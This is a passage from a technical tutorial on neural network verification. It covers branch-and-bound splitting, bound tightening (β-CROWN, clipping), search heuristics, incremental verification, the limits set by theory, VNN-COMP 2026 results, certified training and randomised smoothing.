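| $h_1$ inactive | $0.5h_2 + 1 \le 2$ | proved |
| $h_1$ active | $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3$ | undecided |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ | proved |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ active | $2x_1 \le 2$ | proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole input square, so $y \le 2.5$ holds for every input in it. The network has four on/off patterns, but the proof needs only three cases because the bound for $h_1$ inactive covers two patterns. Large networks can be verified only because a single bound can cover many patterns in this way.

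The other way to split is to cut the range of an input. Halving the range of $x_1$ gives an upper bound of 1.33 on the left half, which proves the property there, and 2.67 on the right half. Halving the right half again gives 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes are enough here too. Halving the range of $x_2$ first would have been a wasted step, because the bound is 2.67 in both halves.

Splitting on neurons is complete for ReLU networks, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A network with $K$ ReLUs has none left to approximate after at most $K$ splits along any branch. The output is then an exact linear function of the inputs, and the conditions that fix the neurons are linear too. Maximising the output is therefore a linear program, whose solution either proves the property for this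 case or is a real counterexample. There are at most $2^K$ such final cases, so the algorithm always finishes. However, an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so completeness is useful in practice only if the bounds prove most cases after a few splits.

Input splitting has no such guarantee. The three neuron cases in the table prove the property "$y \le 2$". But however finely a tester divides the input square, one box contains the corner (1, 1), where $y$ is exactly 2 and $h_2$ is 0. The upper line for the ReLU on $h_2$ lies slightly above zero there, so the bound for this box always exceeds 2. Input splitting works well for controllers with a handful of inputs, but it scales badly, since halving every input of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

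### Carrying the split into the bounds

Fixing $h_1$ as active also restricts the inputs to the half of the square where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. A calculation that ignores this restriction can produce a worse bound than the one found before the split. The lower bound on $y$ was 0 for the whole square. With $h_1$ active, the ReLU on $h_1$ outputs $h_1$ and the lower line for the other ReLU is 0, so $y \ge h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The minimum of this over the whole square is −2, at (−1, −1), which is outside that half.

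β-CROWN, a method from 2021, includes the restriction by means of a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Since $h_1$ is not negative in this case, subtracting $\beta h_1$ can only lower the bound, so the result is still valid:

$$y \;\ge\; h_1 - \beta h_1 = (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2) \;\ge\; -2\,|1 - \beta|.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the poor bound of −2, and with $\beta = 1$ it is 0. For a neuron fixed as inactive, the added term has the opposite sign. In a deeper network, back-substitution adds the term when it reaches the layer of the split neuron, then continues to the inputs as usual.

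Each split neuron gets its own multiplier, and the verifier improves the multipliers by gradient steps together with the slopes $\alpha$ that α-CROWN already adjusts. These steps need no linear-programming solver, and a graphics processor can do them for many cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after this combination of slopes and multipliers.

Cutting planes tighten the bounds further. These are linear inequalities that every possible counterexample must satisfy, but that exclude some of the impossible points allowed by treating each ReLU separately. One example is the constraint on both ReLUs in the previous section, which proves "$y \le 2.5$" without any split. GCP-CROWN, another part of α,β-CROWN, gives each inequality its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits.

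BICCOS, a later extension, derives cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. Let $z_i$ be 1 if ReLU $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. If the verifier has proved the case in which ReLU 3 is on and ReLU 8 is off, no counterexample can have that combination, so every counterexample satisfies

$$z_3 + (1 - z_8) \le 1.$$

The inequality is valid in every other part of the search as well, so work on one branch can shorten another.

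### Clipping the input region

Bounds on hidden neurons determine how tight the ReLU lines are, but recomputing these bounds after every split takes too long, so verifiers usually compute them once at the start and keep them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three hidden layers in which full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case. Its method, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, updates the same bounds in 0.3 seconds by reusing linear formulas the verifier has already calculated.

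It does so by discarding inputs that no longer matter. On the two-input network, the first pass gives $y \le x_1 + 2$. This bound already proves "$y \le 2.5$" wherever $x_1 \le 0.5$, so only the strip with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 needs more work. On the strip, $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The upper line for each ReLU becomes $0.8h + 0.4$, and

$$y \;\le\; 0.8(h_1 + h_2) + 0.8 \;=\; 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4.$$

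Two passes of bounds have proved the property without a split.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. In general, the verifier has a linear condition $a \cdot x + c \le 0$ that the remaining inputs must satisfy. The condition can come from the output bound, as here, or from fixing a neuron. For an input with $a_i > 0$, the new upper limit is

$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{-c - \sum_{j \ne i} \min_{x_j} a_j x_j}{a_i},$$

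unless the old limit was already lower. A negative $a_i$ gives a new lower limit by the same formula. If a lower limit ends up above the corresponding upper limit, the case contains no inputs and the verifier can discard it.

Relaxed clipping always leaves a box, which makes it fast but sometimes useless. The condition $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ cuts away half of the square, yet each input can still take every value from −1 to 1, so the box stays the same. Complete clipping uses the exact region. Suppose a neuron computes $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which can be as low as −1.5 on the square. With a multiplier $\beta$ for the condition, the lower bound is

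$$-|1 - \beta| - |0.5 - \beta|,$$

which reaches its maximum of −0.5 for any $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1. This is the neuron's true minimum on the remaining half.

Such a function consists of straight pieces that meet where one of the absolute values is zero, so the verifier can find the exact maximum by sorting those points. When there are several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. The commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy.

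They measured the effect of clipping on three benchmarks with input splitting. The first, LSNC, concerns the stability of a neural controller, and the last, NN4Sys, contains networks that replace parts of computer systems such as database indexes:

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Seconds, no clipping | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
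| LSNC | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cases on LSNC by 96% but the running time by only 27%, and on NN4Sys it nearly doubled the running time. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of speed when the work per case differs. Across the three benchmarks, clipping helped prove only one more property, on ACAS Xu.

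The benefit was larger on harder control problems. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. It proved the property in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and with complete clipping in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases. For a version with a larger range of states, it finished within three days only with complete clipping.

Zhou and colleagues also tried complete clipping with neuron splitting on image classifiers. These are the numbers of properties proved, with an upper limit on how many could be true:

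| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped more on the small OVAL22 networks, and clipping helped more on the two larger benchmarks. The gains add up because the two techniques tighten different things, but 37 of the CIFAR-100 properties were still undecided.

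### Choosing where to split

A poor choice of neuron to split can double the number of cases without proving any of them. BaBSR, a widely used rule for choosing, estimates how much each unstable ReLU loosens the final bound. In $y \le x_1 + 2$, the constant 2 comes from the upper lines of the two ReLUs, which contribute 1 each, so either is a reasonable first choice. If the output were $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, the contributions would be 1 and 0.1, so the verifier should split on $h_1$.

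Such an estimate takes little time but ignores what the split does to later layers. DeepSplit tries to include these indirect effects. FSB uses estimates only to make a shortlist, then computes quick bounds for each candidate and picks the best. This takes longer per split but saves time overall if it avoids enough useless cases.

### The order of a combined run

A verifier should try the fastest methods first, since a single violation ends the run and a loose bound is sometimes enough for a proof:

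1. Search for a violation with PGD or a short fuzzing run.
2. Compute bounds for the whole input region, first with fixed slopes and then with adjusted ones.
3. If the property is still undecided, split it into cases and continue until the time runs out.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in VNN-COMP 2026, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops after step 2. The results that Ladner and colleagues report therefore show roughly what splitting adds. On the sentence classifier safeNLP, SuperSimple found all 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found, but only 161 of its 418 proofs. On ACAS Xu, it found 38 of 47 violations and 54 of 139 proofs. Some of the difference may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, the results fit the methods, since attacks find most violations quickly and most of the remaining work is proving true properties.

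NNV follows a similar order with different techniques. It simulates a fixed number of inputs, then computes a coarse star-set approximation, then a tighter one, and finally, where possible, the exact set of outputs.

ACT divides this work among three tiers. The front end translates networks and properties into a common internal representation, so the later stages don't have to handle each file format. The back end performs the abstract interpretation, called "abstract execution" in ACT, and splits undecided properties into cases. It generates the constraints separately from solving them, so Gurobi is optional. It also compares sampled runs of the network with the computed bounds to catch errors in the verifier. The pipeline connects the other two tiers and contains the batch fuzzer.

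Like the fuzzer, the branch-and-bound code works in batches, bounding many cases together. Ladner and colleagues say ACT's search design draws on several earlier works, including eager falsification, Monte Carlo tree search and a search based on simulated annealing. All three look for counterexamples during splitting.

### Splitting towards a counterexample

Plain branch and bound handles cases in the order it creates them. The order hardly matters if the property is true, because the verifier has to prove every case, but if the property is false, a good order can lead to a counterexample after a few cases instead of thousands.

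Eager falsification, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies this idea to local robustness by treating the comparison with each incorrect class as a separate problem. It starts with the classes most similar to the correct one, so for a handwritten 4 it might check 9 before 0.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, rank the cases that arise from splitting neurons. Their tool, ABONN, gives each undecided case a score, called its counterexample potentiality:

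$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the margin by which the bounds satisfy the property, so it is negative for an undecided case. For the property $y \le 2.5$, if the upper bound on $y$ is 3, the margin is −0.5. Dividing by the lowest margin, $\hat p_{\min}$, puts the second term between 0 and 1. A case scores higher if its bounds miss the property by more. It also scores higher if it is still undecided after many splits, because by then little over-approximation remains to explain the failure. A case scores $-\infty$ if it is proved and $+\infty$ if it contains a confirmed counterexample.

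The depth term has little influence on the ranking when the network is large. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 6,244 ReLUs, twenty more splits raise the score by 0.0016, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the bounds.

Always following the highest score can trap the search in an unproductive branch, because loose bounds may look like a serious violation. ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to spread the effort. Starting from the original problem, it moves to whichever child has the higher value of

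$$R + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the best score found below that child, $n$ the number of cases explored there and $N$ the number below the parent, counting the parent itself. When it reaches a case that has not been split, it splits it, bounds both parts and passes the better score back up. With $c = 0.2$ and $N = 11$, a child with a score of 0.60 and seven explored cases has the value 0.77. Its sibling with a score of 0.55 and three cases has 0.80, so ABONN explores the sibling next.

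Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems, while plain branch and bound solved 76 and α,β-CROWN solved 110. On two smaller MNIST networks, ABONN solved 149 of 216, slightly fewer than the 154 solved by plain branch and bound.

Oliva, the tool that Zhang, Bandara and colleagues describe, uses the same score with simpler searches. One version always follows the higher score. The other imitates simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many poor moves at first and fewer later. If two children have scores $R_1 > R_2$, it picks between them at random with probability

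$$e^{-(R_1 - R_2)/T},$$

and otherwise takes the better one. The temperature $T$ starts at 1 and falls by 1% per round. For scores of 0.6 and 0.5, this probability is 90% at the start and about 13% after 300 rounds.

The numbers of problems solved, again within 1,000 seconds each, were:

| Network | Problems | Plain branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
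| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |

The greedy version solved 539 of the 690 problems, while plain branch and bound solved 276. The largest speed-up over plain branch and bound was 81 times, but the median was 2.2 times. As expected, the gain came mainly from false properties, and true ones took about as long as with plain branch and bound. However, ABONN was also faster on true properties of one CIFAR-10 network. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to an interaction with the rule for choosing neurons.

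These results probably overstate what the search order would add to a current verifier. Both teams used a machine with eight processor cores and list no graphics processor. This puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it relies on bounding many cases in parallel. Both teams also chose problems that plain branch and bound could not settle without splitting. Neither team included PGD on its own as a baseline, so it is unclear how many of the counterexamples PGD would have found within seconds in step 1 of a combined run. If PGD finds most of them, the order of the cases matters only for the few that it misses.

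One practical advantage of annealing is that a tester can repeat it with a different random seed. In tests on 34 violated problems, repeated runs often found counterexamples that ABONN missed on hard problems. Repeated runs take more computing time, but extra time did not always help ABONN, which still failed on at least one problem when Zhang and colleagues let it run past the time limit.

Batching should also make the order less important, because a graphics processor that bounds hundreds of cases at once will often include the right one even if the ranking is crude. ACT combines batches with guided search, but the experiments with ABONN and Oliva do not test that combination.

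### Reusing an earlier proof

Developers often retrain a network slightly or convert it to lower precision, and every change invalidates the old proof. Incremental verification saves some of the work of reverifying the network by reusing the old tree of splits. The first version, by Ugare and colleagues in 2023, starts from the final cases of the earlier run instead of the original problem.

Suppose retraining changes the output of the two-input network to $1.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. The earlier proof of "$y \le 2.5$" computed bounds for five cases, two of which were undecided. The verifier can go directly to the other three, where the new upper bounds are 2, 2.2 and 2.2, and prove the property again with three calculations. It takes only the splits from the old tree and recomputes every bound, so the result is sound even if the network has changed a lot, though the old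 splits may then be poor choices. A later method also uses the old bounds to estimate how much further each case needs splitting.

When the network stays the same and only the property changes, a verifier can reuse facts as well as splits. The verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that cannot contain a counterexample. A conflict remains valid for a later query on the same network if the new input region and set of forbidden outputs lie within the original ones, because narrowing either cannot create a new counterexample.

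A solver for logical formulas then combines the conflicts. Suppose earlier runs ruled out "ReLU 3 off and ReLU 8 on" and "ReLU 3 off and ReLU 8 off". As soon as a new search fixes ReLU 3 as off, the solver can infer that ReLU 8 can be neither on nor off, so the verifier can discard the case without splitting it further.

Reusing conflicts is useful for finding the largest radius at which a network is robust, which requires many queries about the same image. If the verifier finds a violation at a radius of 0.05, the conflicts from that run still hold at 0.025. Conflicts from a smaller radius cannot be reused at a larger one, because the additional inputs might include a counterexample with the same neuron pattern. Elsaleh and colleagues added the technique to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

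## Estimating whether a network is small enough to verify

Branch and bound can in principle decide every property of a ReLU network, but a tester needs to know whether it will finish in hours or centuries. Developers usually describe a network's size by its number of parameters (its weights and constants), but this number is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. In VNN-COMP 2026, several tools decided every property of a group of networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. On another benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided for vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

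### What makes a property expensive

The computation needed for verification depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons. A stable ReLU is linear throughout the input region, because it always either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) describes a method that uses this linearity to build a smaller network before verification starts. Finding every stable neuron is NP-complete, so the method relies on CROWN's bounds, which can miss some.

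With $k$ unstable neurons, there are up to $2^k$ on/off patterns to check. The quadrotor proof in the previous section handled 1.1 billion cases in 22 hours, or about 14,000 per second. At that rate, checking every pattern would take:

| Unstable neurons | Patterns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 million | 75 seconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 21 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2.5 years |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 2,600 years |

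This is the worst case, and a single bound often covers many patterns. But small reductions matter because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, tighter bounds that stabilise some neurons shrink the worst case by a multiplicative factor. Stabilising ten ReLUs shrinks it by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A neuron that is unstable on the whole region can be stable on part of it. On the two-input network, both ReLUs are stable wherever $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents a method that detects such neurons during the search, without altering the network.

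The perturbation radius and the number of inputs that can vary determine how many neurons are unstable. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights $w_i$ and receives the value $h_0$ at the centre of the region. It is unstable exactly if

$$|h_0| < \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

At the point (0.5, 0.1) on the two-input network, $h_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2 = 0.4$. All the weights are 1 or −1, so the right-hand side is $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ both ReLUs are stable, and the network is the linear function $2x_1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ one ReLU is unstable, and at $\varepsilon = 0.35$ both are.

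The sum includes only the inputs that can vary. If a neuron has 784 weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its value can change by up to 3.9 when all the pixels vary, but by only 0.005 when a single pixel varies.

This helps explain how tools can verify properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. About 124 million of these are in the last three layers, which have only 9,192 neurons. The convolutional layers reuse fewer than 15 million weights across 13.5 million neurons. Each neuron in the first convolutional layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The VNN-COMP properties for VGG-16 cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

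Deeper networks take more computation to verify because bounds get looser from layer to layer, which leaves more neurons that the verifier can't show to be stable. Operations other than ReLU can add even more computation. An attention layer multiplies uncertain values by each other, so fixing neurons as on or off does not make it linear.

A benchmark called Relusplitter shows the effect of unstable neurons most directly. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. One way to do this uses the fact that a ReLU whose input $h$ always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs $h$, and

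$$h = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - h).$$

Both ReLUs on the right are unstable. The property is exactly as true as before, but harder to prove.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) combines several such measures into a difficulty profile. The profile includes the share of unstable neurons, a measure based on interval bounds, an estimate of the number of linear pieces the network has within the region, and how close the property comes to being violated. Closeness matters because a small margin leaves little room for over-approximation. On the two-input network, splitting the inputs proves "$y \le 2.5$" with three boxes, but needs more and more boxes as the limit approaches 2.

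A tester can therefore begin by running CROWN at the intended radius and counting the unstable neurons. If there are no more than about 30, even the worst case may be manageable. If there are thousands, the outcome depends on how loose the bounds are, and the only reliable way to estimate it is to run a full verifier on a few dozen typical properties.

### Limits set by theory

Better programming cannot remove all of this cost. Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof works by encoding 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, in a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

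$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - (1 - b) - c)$$

is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding up one such term per clause gives zero exactly when the whole formula is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero only at the two ends of that range, so a second output can rule out everything else. A verifier that always answered such queries quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a way to do that.

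VNN-COMP has a benchmark of 100 networks built like this, half of them from formulas with a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT and NNV each found all 50 solutions, but ACT proved only one of the other 50 formulas unsolvable and NNV proved none. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right, so formulas with at most 100 variables can still be solved.

Methods that enclose each ReLU in its own convex shape also have a limit on how tight their bounds can be, which is why none of them could prove "$y \le 2.5$" without splitting. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to compute the tightest bounds that any such method could give on real image classifiers. These bounds did little to close the gap between the radius that existing verifiers could prove and the radius at which PGD found violations.

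Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Training can therefore make interval analysis more useful, but cannot enable it to prove every true specification.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP measures what is feasible in practice. Its 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per property on the sentence classifier safeNLP to about 20 minutes on VGG-16.

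With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150, one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. The tool with the most points on a benchmark then receives a score of 100 for it, and the others receive a proportional share, with zero as the minimum. This gives a benchmark with 12 properties the same weight as one with 1,080. The results for the main track were:

| Place | Tool | Developers | Score | Correct | Incorrect |
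|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA and Université Paris-Saclay | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
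| 7 | Bright | University of Kent | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | Vanderbilt University | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | University of New South Wales | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | Stony Brook University | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | David Shriver | 0 | 254 | 955 |

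NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties correctly but scored zero on that benchmark because of the penalty for its 86 incorrect answers. Agate placed last mostly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

The next table compares network size with the share of properties solved. A dash means that the tool solved none or did not enter.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | SuperSimple | ACT |
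|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | – | 62.5% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 95.7% |
| LSNC (controller stability) | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10.0% | – | – |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 96.9% | 76.2% | 67.0% |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 83.3% | – | – |
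| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99.0% | 98.0% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% | 55.0% | 17.5% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 59.5% | 16.5% | 24.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 80.0% | 2.2% | – | – |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% | 35.0% | – | 100% |

Most tools solved few of the properties in the LSNC benchmark, although its networks were the smallest. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than an eighth of them. These properties cover whole regions of a controller's states. MetaRoom's networks were much larger but easier to verify, because its properties cover only camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of a tiny fraction of a degree.

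α,β-CROWN solved all the properties in 13 of the 24 benchmarks and 94% of the total. Of the 209 it did not solve, 190 belong to five benchmarks of image classifiers:

- 77 on vision transformers
- 40 on CIFAR-100
- 28 on small fully connected image classifiers with a 30-second limit
- 23 on TinyImageNet
- 22 on networks trained to be verifiable

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round their activations to 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN decided 36 properties of these networks, and all 36 were violated.

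These shares depend on how the proposers chose the properties. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed every property that plain CROWN could prove, which is why SuperSimple has no proofs on either benchmark. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which PGD found a violation. A tester who uses unfiltered images at the same radius should expect to solve a larger share. But the transformers are unusually small and shallow, because the proposers simplified them to make verification possible.

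### Vibecheck and ACT

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines zonotopes, star sets, adjustable ReLU slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, which builds on papers going back to 2018. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers and solved one more TinyImageNet property than α,β-CROWN. The same group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Vibecheck relies heavily on published methods, but its result shows that building a competitive verifier from them no longer takes years of programming.

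ACT came tenth, 15 points behind the deliberately minimal SuperSimple, partly because it entered only 14 benchmarks. On those 14, ACT scored 650 points to SuperSimple's 569. It solved 90% of the properties on Relusplitter, compared with SuperSimple's 43%, but none on VGG-16, TinyImageNet or the networks trained to be verifiable. On a benchmark about distorted digits, it solved 65 of 72 properties but scored zero because its other seven answers were incorrect.

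ACT's perfect result on the vision transformers is doubtful. It reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so a large lead on a harder type of network would be surprising. Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision transformer benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because the proposers had removed properties whose violations were easy to find. Without this benchmark, ACT would have 550 points and still rank tenth.

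Similarly, a year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* listed NNV as proving 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 properties, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). When the organisers also accepted counterexamples with tiny rounding differences, 19 of those proofs counted as incorrect, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

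### Progress since 2025

The 2025 competition had seven tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won that too, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. These are the shares of properties solved on four image benchmarks, the last of which tests a small version of the object detector YOLO:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | NeuralSAT, 2025 | NeuralSAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
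| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 56.0% | 68.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 87.5% | 88.5% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Vision transformers | 62.5% | 61.5% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| YOLO | 84.7% | 91.7% | 72.2% | 88.9% |

α,β-CROWN's gain on CIFAR-100 looks like a large advance, but NeuralSAT gained almost as much, and both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. The organisers draw new properties for several benchmarks each year, so much of the gain probably comes from an easier selection. On vision transformers, neither tool improved.

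Other tools did improve. The ACAS Xu properties are the same every year, and NNV went from solving 59% of them to 95%. PyRAT went from 21% to 84% on NN4Sys, the computer-systems benchmark.

### Training a network to be verifiable

A developer who controls the training can make verification much faster. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) proposes training the network to have more neurons whose lower and upper bounds have the same sign, so that the verifier has fewer ReLUs to split.

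Most later methods train directly on the verifier's bounds and are known as certified training. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example. Certified training computes interval bounds on the class scores for the whole box around the example, assumes the worst scores that those bounds allow, and lowers the resulting loss. Early in training the intervals are so wide that this loss overestimates the danger badly, and minimising it alone produces a cautious network with low accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes it with the loss from an adversarial attack:

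$$L = (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{interval}}, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the network easier to verify and usually less accurate. The final check can still use a tighter method than intervals.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train six networks for VNN-COMP 2026. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust:

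| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

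These networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones, which classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their accuracy is about 84% at a radius of 2/255 and 57% at 8/255. Few products would be usable at 57% accuracy, even though a change of 8/255 is barely visible.

The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be more robust. If all the undecided properties were true, its figure would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The experiment's 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing time.

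### Probabilistic guarantees for larger networks

Randomised smoothing gives robustness guarantees for networks that are far too large for bounds. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put it into its standard form in 2019. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If that class has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$ under the noise, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

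$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16. The formula makes no assumptions about the network's architecture, so it applies to transformers as well as ReLU networks.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates a lower limit from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The radius is then $3.8\sigma$, the largest this many samples can establish. More noise increases the possible radius but makes the images harder to classify.

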